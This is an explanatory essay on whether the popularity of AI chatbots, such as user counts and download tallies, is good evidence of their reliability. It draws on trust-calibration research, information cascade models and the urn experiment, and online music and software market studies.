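# Popularity and verification in public trust of AI systems

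## What it means to trust a system because others use it

A tenant who wants help reading a rental contract might ask a chatbot, a program that answers typed questions in ordinary prose. Several companies offer similar-looking chatbots, and a beginner has no quick way to find out which gives the most accurate answers. So the tenant chooses the one that friends and colleagues use. People pick plumbers and restaurants the same way, and it usually works well enough.

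The tenant followed a popularity cue, which is any visible sign of how many people use or approve of something, such as a user count, ranking, rating or thumbs-up. Psychologists call the habit of acting on such cues social proof. The term comes from Robert Cialdini's 1984 book *Influence* and covers cases where people who are unsure what to do copy others because they assume the others know more. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, supplied such a cue in July 2026 when it announced more than a billion active users, as BNN Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). The figure shows that ChatGPT is widely used, but it is less clear whether wide use indicates anything about the accuracy of its answers.

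### Trust, reliance and calibration

Researchers distinguish trusting a system from using it, although the two mean nearly the same thing in everyday speech. Most start from *Trust in automation* (2004), in which the engineers John Lee and Katrina See review older machinery such as autopilots, factory controllers and warning signals. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and that person could lose something if it fails. Reliance is the behaviour of depending on what the system does. Workload, time pressure and self-confidence affect whether trust leads to reliance. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still leave it off because setting it up takes too long.

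People can also rely on a system they distrust. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students about where they turn for help with coursework. The students rated human teaching assistants as more credible than AI, yet avoided them for fear of looking incompetent. One student called AI "terrible at math" but used it anyway because at 2 AM there was nobody else to ask. Eight interviews cannot show how common such reliance is, but they do show that it happens. Usage statistics would count that student the same way as an enthusiast.

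Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's reliability. Lee and See describe cases of both too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit these could have provided. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants who trusted a chatbot more did better on questions it had answered correctly and worse on questions it had got wrong.

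Lee and See add that trust should be specific, since an operator may have good reason to trust one mode of a machine and little reason to trust another. A user count covers a whole product, so at best it can support a general impression of ChatGPT, while the tenant needs to know how reliable it is on rental contracts.

Verification means checking a system's reliability, or one particular answer, against independent evidence. People can verify without being suspicious. In the survey in *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), respondents often described checking as a routine part of using a tool they generally trusted.

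### Why users seldom check

People usually notice a faulty pump fairly soon, but a wrong answer from a chatbot reads just like a right one, and people tend to judge what they can see. Large language models, the software inside chatbots, sometimes produce false statements. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) describes how coherent wording and a confident tone lead users to overrate the answers, and how references raise trust even when the model has made them up. In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), beginners used ChatGPT to make charts. Several considered it trustworthy because it followed their instructions or because the chart looked clean. The researchers found only three attempts to check the data.

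Chatbot answers often give users little to check them with. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 exchanges from two collections of real chatbot conversations. Among answers with a checkable claim, 31.9% invoked research, experts or some other outside authority, and 1.33% included a web address. The detector for appeals to authority picks up some false positives, and a correction based on a small audit lowers the first figure to about 21%, still far above the share with a web address. Users visibly asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of these exchanges. The logs do not record what users looked up elsewhere, so the true rate of checking could be higher. But many of the visible checks consisted of asking the chatbot whether it was sure, which does not provide independent evidence.

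AI systems also make errors where users would not look for them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test from Google, contains 544 easy questions in groups of four near-identical versions. One asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. On a single try, the best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When the researchers counted a group as solved only if a model answered all four versions correctly four times each, the average for those five models fell to 85.8%. The pattern of errors is more informative than these rates, which overstate everyday failure because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had answered wrong. A model that failed one version was only slightly more likely to fail the next, so a user who catches a mistake learns little about where the next one will be.

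Human intuition about difficulty does not help much either. Across 19 kinds of task, those hardest for people tended to be easiest for the models. The models nearly always got logical deduction right, where people made mistakes, but they made mistakes in counting objects and reading text in pictures. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) treats this unevenness as a search problem, in which what a user gets from a system depends on finding where it is reliable, and the user does not know this at the start. A few good answers to familiar questions are therefore weak evidence that a system will answer an unfamiliar one well.

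Some of this would correct itself over time if people learned how their answers had turned out, but often they do not. The tenant may never have a dispute over the clause that the chatbot misread. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), a study of conversation records, calls such cases the "Confidence Trap", in which the system presents something false with certainty, the user accepts it and leaves satisfied, and the conversation looks like a success. In an experiment reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues showed 5,151 American AI users a chatbot's answer to a gardening, mathematical or medical question, in some conditions with a confidence rating or source icons. These additions had a small effect on how people judged the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once the researchers revealed whether the answer was correct. The experiment did not test popularity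 cues, but a user count can also sway people until they learn whether the answer was right, which in ordinary use may never happen.

A user could consult published tests instead of relying on personal experience, but the tests take some expertise to read. In Kelly and colleagues' results, Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single-try accuracy and by 29.4 points on the sixteen-in-a-row measure. Both gaps are real, but to decide which one matters for a rental contract, the tenant would have to understand the scoring. The tenant would also have to know that another language model graded the answers and that refusals count as failures, which accounts for a small part of Opus's deficit.

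Skipping the check can be reasonable, because checking takes time. An interviewee in the study by Warren and colleagues said she would click on a source but probably not read it properly in a rush. When the same researchers surveyed 1,000 American AI users in May 2025, 14 said they always verified answers, 39 said they never did, and the rest said they sometimes did. Lee and See argue that an operator who only occasionally monitors a fairly reliable machine may be striking a good balance between the effort of monitoring and the chance of a fault. The same applies to someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe. But users need some idea of the failure rate to strike that balance, and with chatbots they often get that idea from other people.

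### Evidence, norm and convenience

Other people's opinions can be an effective substitute for experience. Lee and See describe an experiment in which false alarms made people slower to respond to warning signals, but gossip that overstated the alarms' accuracy cancelled this effect. Popularity can work like this gossip, but it also changes behaviour in ways unrelated to belief.

The tenant might take popularity as evidence of quality, reasoning that many people have tried this chatbot and would have left if it were bad. This inference is sound if those people had some knowledge of their own, which economists call a private signal, and their choices reflected it, but not if they were all copying each other. In 1935, Muzafer Sherif showed how completely the inference can fail. He asked people in a dark room how far a point of light was moving, though it was still. They gave different answers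 alone, but in groups they settled on a common one and kept to it when he later tested them alone. They had relied on one another for information that none of them had. Theorists have since worked out how even careful reasoners can end up in a similar position, through what they call an information cascade.

Higher stakes can make people rely more on others, because they care more about being right. In a 1996 experiment by Robert Baron and colleagues, people saw a picture of a culprit too briefly to be sure, then heard three planted participants pick the wrong man from a line-up. The real participants repeated the wrong answer 35% of the time when they thought the exercise was a trial run, and 51% of the time when they believed the police would use the test.

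Popularity can also set a norm for what people in a group do or approve of. An employee who thinks poorly of the office chatbot may still use it because everyone else does, and because nobody gets blamed when the standard choice goes wrong. Pal and colleagues cite earlier studies of legal and organisational settings in which reliance varied more with pressure to answer to others than with measured trust.

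A widely used system is also convenient, because it comes with tutorials and add-ons, and colleagues can open its files and help fix problems. Convenience is a good reason to choose a system, and sometimes outweighs a rival's greater accuracy, but it isn't evidence that the system's answers are correct. A large user base might improve a product because more people report faults, but the evidence for that would be whether the company fixed them.

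Only popularity as evidence gives anyone grounds to believe that a system is reliable, but all three produce the same visible result, one more user. To the next newcomer, someone who joined because their office required it looks like another person who found the product good.

### What a user count counts

The value of a user count as evidence therefore depends on who is counted. The number of people who tried a system once shows that it attracted attention, perhaps through news coverage or a free offer, but it would be the same if most of them had been disappointed. People who kept using the system are better evidence, because they had some experience with it and did not leave. However, they could judge only what they noticed, so their continued use is a fair guide to speed and ease of use but a poor one to undiscovered errors. Some users never chose the system. If a company adds an AI assistant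 to its email program and switches it on for every customer, the user count rises by the size of the customer list, and the increase is evidence only of the company's decision.

OpenAI's headline user count doesn't show how satisfied ChatGPT's users are or how long they have used it. In early December 2026, the company reported more than 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying users, according to a Bloomberg story relayed by the Chinese news site DoNews in *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. About one user in twelve therefore pays. Paying is a stronger sign of satisfaction than opening a free app, though an employer may be paying. A month earlier, Adam Fry, who runs OpenAI's consumer products, had given the same 1.2 billion figure. *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, reported that 200 million of those users had come in two months. If so,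 at least a sixth of the weekly users had not been weekly users two months before. Rapid growth attracts attention, but it also means that a larger share of users have had little time to judge the system.

The total also doesn't distinguish between kinds of use. Someone who asks for birthday poem ideas and someone who asks about a drug interaction each add one to it.

### Popularity against evidence, and lock-in

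The first question is whether popularity affects trust more than evidence of reliability does. Sales and sign-ups cannot answer this, because the office employee and the 2 AM student both add to them without trusting the system. A good test would give people information about both a system's popularity and its reliability, vary each separately, and measure what they believe as well as what they do.

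The second is when trust becomes locked in, so that it stays wrong even after correcting evidence is available. Lee and See describe a loop that could produce this in a single operator. People watch a highly trusted machine less, so they miss occasional faults and their trust can keep growing. They don't use a distrusted machine, so they don't see it improve. In one of the studies Lee and See review, operators' trust did not fully recover after the automation became more reliable, so the problem is not limited to excessive trust. Operators' trust normally took a while to fall after a fault and to return after a repair, which Lee and See call inertia. Inertia differs from lock-in because trust does eventually reach the right level. To call trust locked in, one would have to show that people could see the evidence, had time to absorb it, and still did not change their level of trust.

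## The urn experiment: how a crowd can settle on the wrong answer

In 1992 economists published two models in which sensible people copy one another and can all end up wrong, one by Abhijit Banerjee and the other by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch. People in both models copy only because they treat popularity as evidence. They have no desire to fit in and gain nothing from making the same choice as others.

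Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, gives the example of 100 people who choose one after another between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. General opinion slightly favours A, by 51% to 49%. Each person also has a private hint about which is better, and all the hints are equally reliable. Ninety-nine hints favour B, but the person whose hint favours A chooses first and goes into A. The second diner can work out what the first hint was. It cancels her own, so she falls back on general opinion and also chooses A. She would have chosen A whatever her hint, so the third diner learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position she was, as is everyone after. All 100 people eat at A, although their hints taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

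The second diner acted reasonably, but by ignoring her hint she hid it from everyone behind her. Banerjee calls this harm to others a herd externality. He concludes that a group might benefit from agreeing in advance that the first few people will choose without seeing anyone else's choice.

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) proves a more general result. It assumes that people decide in turn whether to adopt something, that each person sees the earlier decisions but not the reasons for them, and that everyone's private signal comes from the same limited range of strengths. Under these assumptions, the chance that an information cascade has started approaches certainty as the line of people grows. One of the paper's examples is a manuscript that two journals have rejected. A referee at a third journal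 who knows this will lean towards rejection, although the first two referees may have agreed only because the second knew of the first's decision.

### Guessing the urn

In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) turned the theory into a game. Urn A held two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and urn B held one "a" and two "b". A die throw, hidden from the players, decided which urn was in use. Each player in turn drew a ball, looked at it privately and guessed aloud which urn it came from. Anderson and Holt paid players who guessed correctly.

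The odds that the urn is A rather than B start at 1 to 1. A ball matches the urn it came from two times in three, so each "a" doubles the odds on A and each "b" halves them. We assume that a player whose evidence is evenly balanced goes by her own ball.

The first player draws an "a" and says A, so everyone can infer her ball. The second player says A if he also draws an "a". If he draws a "b", the evidence is evenly balanced, and he goes by his own ball and says B. Either way, his guess reveals his ball. If both say A, the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of A before the third player draws. Drawing a "b" would lower them only to 2 to 1, so she says A whatever she draws. The fourth player knows this, so he also starts from 4 to 1 and says A whatever he draws. If the first two players disagree, their guesses cancel out and the third player is in the same position as the first. Players therefore start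 copying as soon as one answer is two guesses ahead of the other.

If each ball matches its urn with probability *q*, both players in a pair draw matching balls with probability *q*² and both draw misleading ones with probability (1−*q*)². Otherwise they disagree, and the next pair starts afresh. The chance that the crowd settles on the wrong urn is therefore (1−*q*)²/(*q*²+(1−*q*)²). When *q* is two thirds, this is one ninth divided by five ninths, or 1 in 5. Each pair then has a five in nine chance of settling the crowd's choice, so on average 1.8 pairs, or 3.6 people, guess on their own evidence before the copying begins. By the time six people have guessed, 91% of crowds are copying.

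A million later adopters do not change those odds of 4 to 1. The crowd is right more often than a lone player, who is wrong one time in three. If the players could see each other's balls as well as hear the guesses, they would almost never stay wrong for long. In 101 draws, most of the balls would point to the wrong urn in fewer than one game in a thousand.

The 1992 version by Bikhchandani and colleagues differs only in assuming that a player with balanced evidence tosses a coin, so the second player sometimes agrees with the first by luck. With the same balls, two guesses for A then favor A by odds of only 5 to 2, and the crowd ends up wrong two times in seven.

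The crowd is wrong more often when private evidence is weak. If each person's signal is right only 55% of the time, the crowd settles on the wrong choice 40% of the time, and copying still begins after about four people. Someone who has asked a chatbot a few familiar questions may have a signal about this weak.

In Anderson and Holt's laboratory, cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the early draws made one possible. As the theory predicts, players gave up their own evidence to follow the pattern. They were playing for money in front of strangers and had no obvious reason to please anyone. An unlucky pair of early draws could lead a whole group to choose the wrong urn, which researchers call a reverse cascade.

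The game is simpler than a market for chatbots, where people don't choose in a fixed order or know how good a friend's evidence is. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that the strict order matters less than it seems, because a player needs to know only the difference between the number of people who adopted and the number who declined. A company's user count gives only the first number and leaves out people who tried the product and chose something else.

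### Ten adopters and ten opinions

When the careful player hears ten people say A, she has to conclude that only two of them gave her any information, which is quite demanding. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) call this kind of rationality unrealistic when people see all their neighbours pick the same restaurant, stock or drug.

Eyster and Rabin (2010), in *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, model people who skip this step. Their naive person understands that others have reasons for their choices, but overlooks that those others were also watching the people before them. She therefore treats each choice as new private evidence. After ten guesses for A in the urn game, she has doubled the odds ten times and puts them at 1,024 to 1, while the careful player stays at 4 to 1.

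In this game the two kinds of player make exactly the same guesses. Both start copying when one guess leads by two, and both crowds are wrong one time in five, so you could not tell them apart from adoption figures alone. The players differ in how sure they are. Eyster and Rabin show that if a careful crowd is wrong 40% of the time, its average confidence cannot exceed 60%, so a crowd that is very often wrong and also nearly certain must contain people who are miscounting.

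Eyster and Rabin then consider a setting that should protect people from mistakes. Private evidence ranges from worthless to conclusive, and people choose a point on a scale that shows exactly how confident they are, instead of choosing between two options. Careful people always reach the truth in this setting because each person's choice reflects everything known so far. Naive people count the early evidence repeatedly. The fourth person counts the first person's signal four times, once directly and three times through the two people in between, and the count doubles with each additional person. In simulations of Eyster and Rabin's main example, 11% of naive crowds became fully confident of the wrong answer. They also describe cases in which naive people do worse on average by watching others than by deciding alone, which never happens to careful people.

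They call their model a deliberate simplification, and few people are likely to be that naive. But a person who counts even some of the copied choices as independent evidence will still grow more confident as the crowd grows.

### What it takes to break a cascade

Suppose everyone is saying A and a testing organisation publishes a result that points to B. The test is right two times in three, so it counts as much as one ball. A careful player's odds on A fall from 4:1 to 2:1. If she then draws a "b", the odds are even, so she goes by her ball and says B. If she draws an "a", she says A. Her guess depends on her ball again, so later players can learn from it, and the cascade is over.

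This doesn't guarantee that the crowd ends up right. If B is the true urn, the next player draws an "a" one time in three, and the copying of A resumes. Otherwise the evidence is evenly balanced, and the crowd still returns to A one time in five. Overall, a wrong crowd has an 8 in 15 chance of correcting itself after one contrary test. If A is the true urn and the test was misleading, the crowd has only a 1 in 15 chance of ending up wrong. A weak test that arrives after the copying has begun is therefore much more likely to correct a wrong crowd than to mislead a right one.

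If a naive player who has heard ten guesses for A sees the same result, her odds on A fall from 1,024:1 to 512:1. If she then draws a "b", they fall to 256:1, and she still says A. It would take nine contrary tests of this quality, with none in favour of A, before her own ball could affect her guess. By then more players would have copied, each adding one to the number of tests needed. The table shows how accurate a single contrary test would have to be for the next player's own ball to matter again.

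| Guesses for A in a row | Careful player's odds on A | Test accuracy needed | Naive player's odds on A | Test accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 67% | 4 to 1 | 67% |
| 5 | 4 to 1 | 67% | 32 to 1 | 94% |
| 10 | 4 to 1 | 67% | 1,024 to 1 | 99.8% |
| 20 | 4 to 1 | 67% | 1,048,576 to 1 | 99.9998% |

A wrong cascade among careful people is a poor example of lock-in, because one ordinary test is enough to reopen the question even after millions have adopted. Among naive people, a wrong cascade can become lock-in very quickly, because they give the test the right weight but set it against a large amount of evidence that doesn't exist.

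Repeated public tests make careful people much more likely to settle on the right answer. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated what happens to a line of 1,000 people whose private signals are right 75% of the time. With no public releases of information, the crowd ends in the correct cascade with probability 0.81. An average of one release, no more accurate than one person's signal, raises this to 0.86, and ten releases raise it to 0.98.

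However, a test published before anyone has chosen can make the crowd more likely to be wrong. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the thirty years of work that followed, explains this with a test slightly more accurate than a private signal. The first person follows the test whatever her own evidence, and so does everyone after her, so nobody's private evidence is revealed. In the urn game, a test that is right 70% of the time would leave the crowd wrong 30% of the time, compared with 20% if the organisation had published nothing. A test would have to be right more than 80% of the time to help. Private evidence also stays hidden when a slightly better-informed person chooses first. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention that judges of the ancient Hebrew high court voted in reverse order of seniority, which kept the junior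 judges from following the senior ones.

Private evidence can also break a cascade if some of it is strong enough. Suppose one player in a thousand has evidence that is right 99 times in 100, and the others know such people exist but not who they are. An expert whose evidence favours B will say B even when the odds on A are 4 to 1. Ordinary players would never do that, so the others infer that they have heard an expert, and the odds swing to about 25 to 1 on B. Each further guess for A now also raises the odds on A slightly, because it makes it a little less likely that a dissenting expert exists. After about 3,300 guesses in a row for A, the odds pass 99 to 1 and even the experts start to copy. The crowd is then wrong about 1 time in 100.

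Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen proved the general version in 2000. Careful people eventually settle on the truth if there is no limit to how strong a private signal can be, because somebody might always hold evidence that outweighs public confidence, but they may not if there is a limit. Bikhchandani and colleagues caution in their survey that the correction can take extremely long, and that no data could distinguish a world where very strong signals are rare from one where they don't exist. For AI systems, the practical question is whether a few people with strong evidence, such as specialists who check answers in their own field, make choices that others can see and recognise as informed, since an expert who quietly stops using a chatbot only lowers the user count by one.

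If later choosers can see how a choice turned out for earlier ones, they keep getting new information after the copying has begun, much as they would from a series of public tests. The 1992 paper includes a possible case from a New Mexico village where 84 farmers grew corn. A new hybrid yielded three times as much as the old seed, and the share of farmers who planted it rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947. Two years later it had fallen to 3%, because the villagers had decided that the hybrid tasted worse. The first harvest showed the yield, but the verdict on taste took longer to spread. If the village had rejected the hybrid at the outset, nobody would have tasted it, so this kind of correction works better against wrong adoption than against wrong rejection. It also requires outcomes that people notice, and the tenant's misread clause may never produce one.

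A cascade can also weaken if people suspect that the thing they are choosing has changed. Software changes often, and a crowd that formed around last year's version of a chatbot has evidence only about that version. In the urn game, though, careful players would go back to relying on their own draws only if they thought there was at least a 44% chance that someone had thrown the die again to choose the urn.

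All of this applies when people treat popularity as evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast cascades with conformity that rests on punishment for deviating or on the benefits of a shared standard. That kind of conformity becomes harder to dislodge as more people join. An employee who uses the office chatbot to avoid blame has no reason to stop when a test shows it is unreliable, at least until coworkers stop.

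### Do people copy too little?

Contrary to the models, laboratory players often stick with their own evidence when the balance of evidence is against it. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled 13 experiments of this kind, with 29,923 decisions by 2,813 participants. That was enough data to estimate how often a player in a given position would have won by going against her own signal. When this was the better choice, most players still followed their signal. The average player gave it up only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, although any odds above 1 to 1 should have been enough. An earlier version of the paper put the players' earnings in these situations at 53% of what they could have won, which Weizsäcker describes as only slightly better than guessing.

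The third player in the urn game can face odds exactly at this threshold. If she hears two guesses for A and draws a "b", the odds are 2 to 1 against her own ball. A careful player copies the earlier guesses, while Weizsäcker's average player is as likely to copy them as to follow her own ball.

In *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, a comment published in the *American Economic Review* in 2013, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) argue that Weizsäcker's method exaggerated players' reluctance to copy others. He estimated everything from the recorded rounds, including how often each urn was in use and how often the balls matched. In a limited number of rounds, these frequencies differ by chance from the true probabilities, which the players knew and were right to use. To check how this affected the result, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues calculated the choices of imaginary players who had correct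 beliefs but sometimes chose at random. Weizsäcker's measure made these players look reluctant to copy, although they were defined to have no such bias.

Ziegelmeyer and colleagues then repeated the analysis with the true frequencies, on a dataset of 30,683 decisions that shares about 95% of its content with Weizsäcker's. Players went against their own signal once the chance that it was wrong reached 61%, compared with 68% in Weizsäcker's analysis. When going against their signal was the better choice, they did so 60% of the time, up from 44%, and earned 87% of what they could have. When following it was better, they did so 92% of the time and earned 93% of what they could have. The bias was smaller but still present, and with a threshold of 61% the third player in the urn game would copy. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also report that the bias was almost absent in a single experiment of their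 own, with almost 20,000 decisions.

The comment is persuasive on the size of the effect, because there is no good reason to judge players against frequencies they could not have known. Both sides agree on its direction, so the laboratory results do not support the idea that people abandon their own judgement as soon as two others agree.

A little stubbornness also helps the group. If everyone waited for a lead of three before copying, the third player in the example would usually be wrong to trust her own ball, since the odds are against it. But on average seven people would reveal their evidence instead of 3.6, and the crowd would be wrong one time in nine instead of one in five. The 2021 survey makes a similar point about overconfident people, who inform everyone after them by sticking to their own evidence.

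It is less clear that the finding carries over to AI systems. Laboratory players know that the ball they draw indicates the right urn two times in three, but someone who has used a chatbot for a week doesn't know how reliable that experience is. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a 1955 experiment by Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard in which people relied more on others when they were less certain of their own judgement. The finding also doesn't rule out naive counting. Eyster and Rabin argue that researchers have concentrated too much on how people weigh their own signal against everyone else's, when a crowd's long-run accuracy depends more on how people weigh the early choosers against the later ones. Someone who gives her own evidence too much weight at the start can still, after fifty people have adopted a system, count forty-eight copied choices as evidence.

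### Whether numbers of believers count

The philosopher Alvin Goldman took up the same question in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), asking how a layperson should decide between experts who disagree, and whether it helps to count how many are on each side. He argued that another expert's agreement adds weight only if that expert would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. Because they would believe a claim whether it was true or false, a thousand of them provide no more evidence than the guru does alone. Goldman did not require complete independence, since an expert who starts from a colleague's view but would have spotted at least some errors in it still adds some evidence.

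In the urn game, a careful player in a cascade on A will say A whether the urn is A or B, so hearing her answer doesn't change the odds that the urn is A.

David Coady objected in *When Experts Disagree* (2006) that Goldman dismisses followers too quickly. People usually choose whom to defer to, so their deference reflects a judgement about the source. Experts are better placed than laypeople to recognise other good experts, and a source that many competent people chose to trust is probably better than one that few did. Jennifer Lackey argued in *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013) that a person can get a belief entirely from someone else and still exercise judgement over it, by watching for signs that the source is unreliable and being ready to drop the belief if they appear. She calls this autonomous dependence and thinks many real cases of agreement among experts are of this kind.

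Coady and Lackey are right that real followers are seldom as passive as the guru's, but the urn game shows that even thoughtful followers can add no evidence. The third player has good reasons for choosing whom to follow, and she would change her mind if the evidence were strong enough. However, no ball she could draw would be strong enough evidence. How much followers add depends on whether they are likely to come across a reason to leave if the choice is bad, and whether anyone else can see that they left.

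Even slight vigilance adds up if an outsider can see how many people left as well as how many stayed, and if the bad chatbot's flaws drive people away. Suppose a good chatbot loses 1 user in 100 over a month and a bad one loses 2, because a few people notice its mistakes. If the people who leave decide separately, and a chatbot has lost 10 of its 1,000 users, the odds that it is the good one rise about 23-fold, even if all 1,000 signed up only because their friends had. If both chatbots lose 1 user in 100, mostly over price or speed, the odds don't change.

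## Download counts in music and software markets

In the urn game, each player gets one ball and chooses between two answers. Most markets offer dozens of products, and people can try a few before choosing one. In 2004 researchers built an online market like this to test whether showing people how popular each product was would change which ones succeeded.

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, to a music site with 48 songs by unknown bands. Visitors picked a song by its title and band name, listened to it, rated it from one to five stars and could then download it for free. The site randomly assigned each visitor to see either the names alone or the names plus the number of earlier downloads. It divided those who saw counts among eight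 "worlds", each with its own tally. All eight worlds started from zero with the same songs and the same mix of visitors, so any differences in which songs became hits had to come from the chance choices of early visitors and later visitors' reactions to them.

Salganik and colleagues defined a song's quality as its share of downloads in the independent group, the visitors who saw no counts and so chose songs without knowing what others liked.

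They ran the experiment twice. In the grid run, the site shuffled the songs for each visitor, so a song's download count didn't affect its position on the page. In the column run, it listed the songs in a single column from most to least downloaded. The figures in the table come from a reanalysis of the data by Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*. The Gini coefficient is 0 when every song has an equal share of downloads and approaches 1 when one song has them all. The gap is the average difference in a song's share between two worlds, or between two random halves of the independent group.

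| Run | Gini, counts hidden | Gini, counts shown | Gap, counts hidden | Gap, counts shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, shuffled | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.5 points | 0.8 points |
| Column, sorted by downloads | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.4 points | 1.3 points |

Showing listeners the download counts made songs' success more unequal and harder to predict. The average share of downloads among the 48 songs was 2.1%. In the run that listed the songs in a column, a song's share typically differed between worlds (separate groups of listeners) by more than half that amount.

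Quality still mattered, since songs that the independent group loved seldom flopped and songs it disliked seldom became hits. In the middle of the range, a song's rank depended heavily on which world it was in. Visitors had no way to notice this, because the people around them agreed and the winners seemed obvious. Salganik and colleagues could see the role of luck only because they had eight worlds to compare, whereas there is only one chatbot market to observe.

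### False counts

Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, deliberately misled visitors about which songs were popular. Their experiment had 12,207 participants. In two worlds, they let real download counts build up and then inverted the ranking. The most downloaded song swapped counts and places with the least downloaded, the second with the 47th, and so on through 24 pairs. After that, the site added real downloads to the false totals, so later visitors could confirm the false ranking or undo it.

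For most songs, later downloads partly confirmed the false ranking. Songs presented as hits gained real popularity and songs presented as flops lost some, but the very best songs recovered in the long run. The false ranking also weakened the link between a song's popularity and its appeal. Total downloads fell, probably because many visitors spent their time on the weak songs at the top of the list and left without finding anything they wanted to keep.

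The sociologist Arnout van de Rijt reanalyzed the same data in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019) and reached a more optimistic conclusion. He argues that the worse of two options can lock in its lead only if people choose it at least as often as the crowd before them did. Suppose 95% of early choosers happen to pick the worse option, which only 15% of people would pick if they chose alone. If the next group compromises halfway between its own taste and the crowd's choice, 55% of it will pick the worse option. That is still a majority, but the lead is smaller, so the people who choose next follow it less.

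The swap put the worse song ahead in 20 of the 24 swapped pairs, and in all 20 its lead then shrank. Van de Rijt also counted downloads by the later half of the visitors for the best and worst songs. The best song beat the worst by 99 to 58 in one world and by 75 to 74 in the other. The second result is nearly a tie, but the best song had started at the bottom of a long scrolling list with the lowest count on the site.

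The two analyses are compatible because they use different baselines. Salganik and Watts asked whether songs did better or worse than they would have without the swap, and van de Rijt asked whether the false head start grew or shrank. A falsely promoted song can gain undeserved downloads while its lead shrinks. Nobody knows where the middling songs would have ended up, because the experiment stopped while the better ones were still gaining.

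Van de Rijt found a similar drift in the 2006 data. He split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and measured how closely each half's ranking matched the independent group's, with 1 as a perfect match. In the grid run, where popularity affected only the number beside a song, the average match rose from 0.63 to 0.78, about as high as a sample of that size allowed. In the column run, where popularity also decided the song's place in the list, the average rose only from 0.57 to 0.66, when 0.75 was achievable, and the match fell in one world.

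To see how the process ends, van de Rijt gave 5,068 online participants seven choices between two options, including wallpapers, song fragments and candidates in an imaginary election. Without counts, 31% to 41% of people chose the less popular option of each pair. He then showed other participants false counts in which that option had about 93% of the choices. The first hundred people picked it about half the time, and later ones picked it less. In all seven cases, the option that people preferred without counts ended up with a majority.

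Van de Rijt did produce lock-in when he restricted what people could see. Each newcomer saw only the options that two randomly chosen predecessors had picked, and if both had picked the same one, the site chose it automatically. If 93% of predecessors had picked the leading option, the site would choose for about 87% of the first newcomers. The less preferred option kept its majority in two of the seven cases. The rule is extreme, but something similar happens when an employer licenses a single chatbot for its whole staff. He concludes that bad products usually stay on top because people can't easily try the alternatives, and seldom because people can't resist the crowd.

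*Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets* (Gautheron et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which people created images. Participants who received popularity feedback made less disruptive changes and tended to extend existing patterns. If makers copy whatever is popular, a crowd has fewer better alternatives to switch to.

False praise may also last longer than false criticism. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment by Muchnik and colleagues on a website similar to Reddit, where users vote comments up or down. The researchers gave one random group of new comments an extra up-vote and another an extra down-vote. The extra up-vote attracted more up-votes, and users did little to counteract it. The extra down-vote attracted more down-votes, but also enough up-votes to cancel them out.

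### Software downloads

A listener can judge a song within a minute. Software is harder to judge, sometimes much harder. When an anti-spyware program finds nothing, the user can't tell whether the computer is clean or the program missed something.

Wenjing Duan, Bin Gu and Andrew Whinston studied software downloads on CNET Download.com, a library of more than 30,000 free and free-to-try programs. The site showed each program's download count, the share of users who had given it a thumbs-up and, for some programs, a CNET review. *Analysis of Herding on the Internet* (2005), an early version of their work, followed spyware removers daily for 24 days. A program's total downloads predicted its share of the next day's downloads. Neither users' ratings nor the arrival of a CNET review had a detectable effect.

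The result for ratings is weak evidence because the method compared each program with itself from day to day, and an average rating hardly changes in 24 days. The estimates also suggest that the effect of past downloads fades as a program ages and would disappear after about 650 days on the site.

In the full study, *Informational cascades and software adoption on the Internet* (Duan, Gu and Whinston, 2009), user reviews had no effect on downloads of the most popular product, but they had a positive effect on the others, which grew stronger further down the ranking. The pattern remained after Duan and colleagues allowed for other explanations, such as word of mouth and the added usefulness of a program that many people already have. Unlike people who chose other products, those who chose the most popular one apparently didn't take other users' opinions into account. If the same holds for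 AI tools, unfavourable reviews would have the least effect on the product with the most users.

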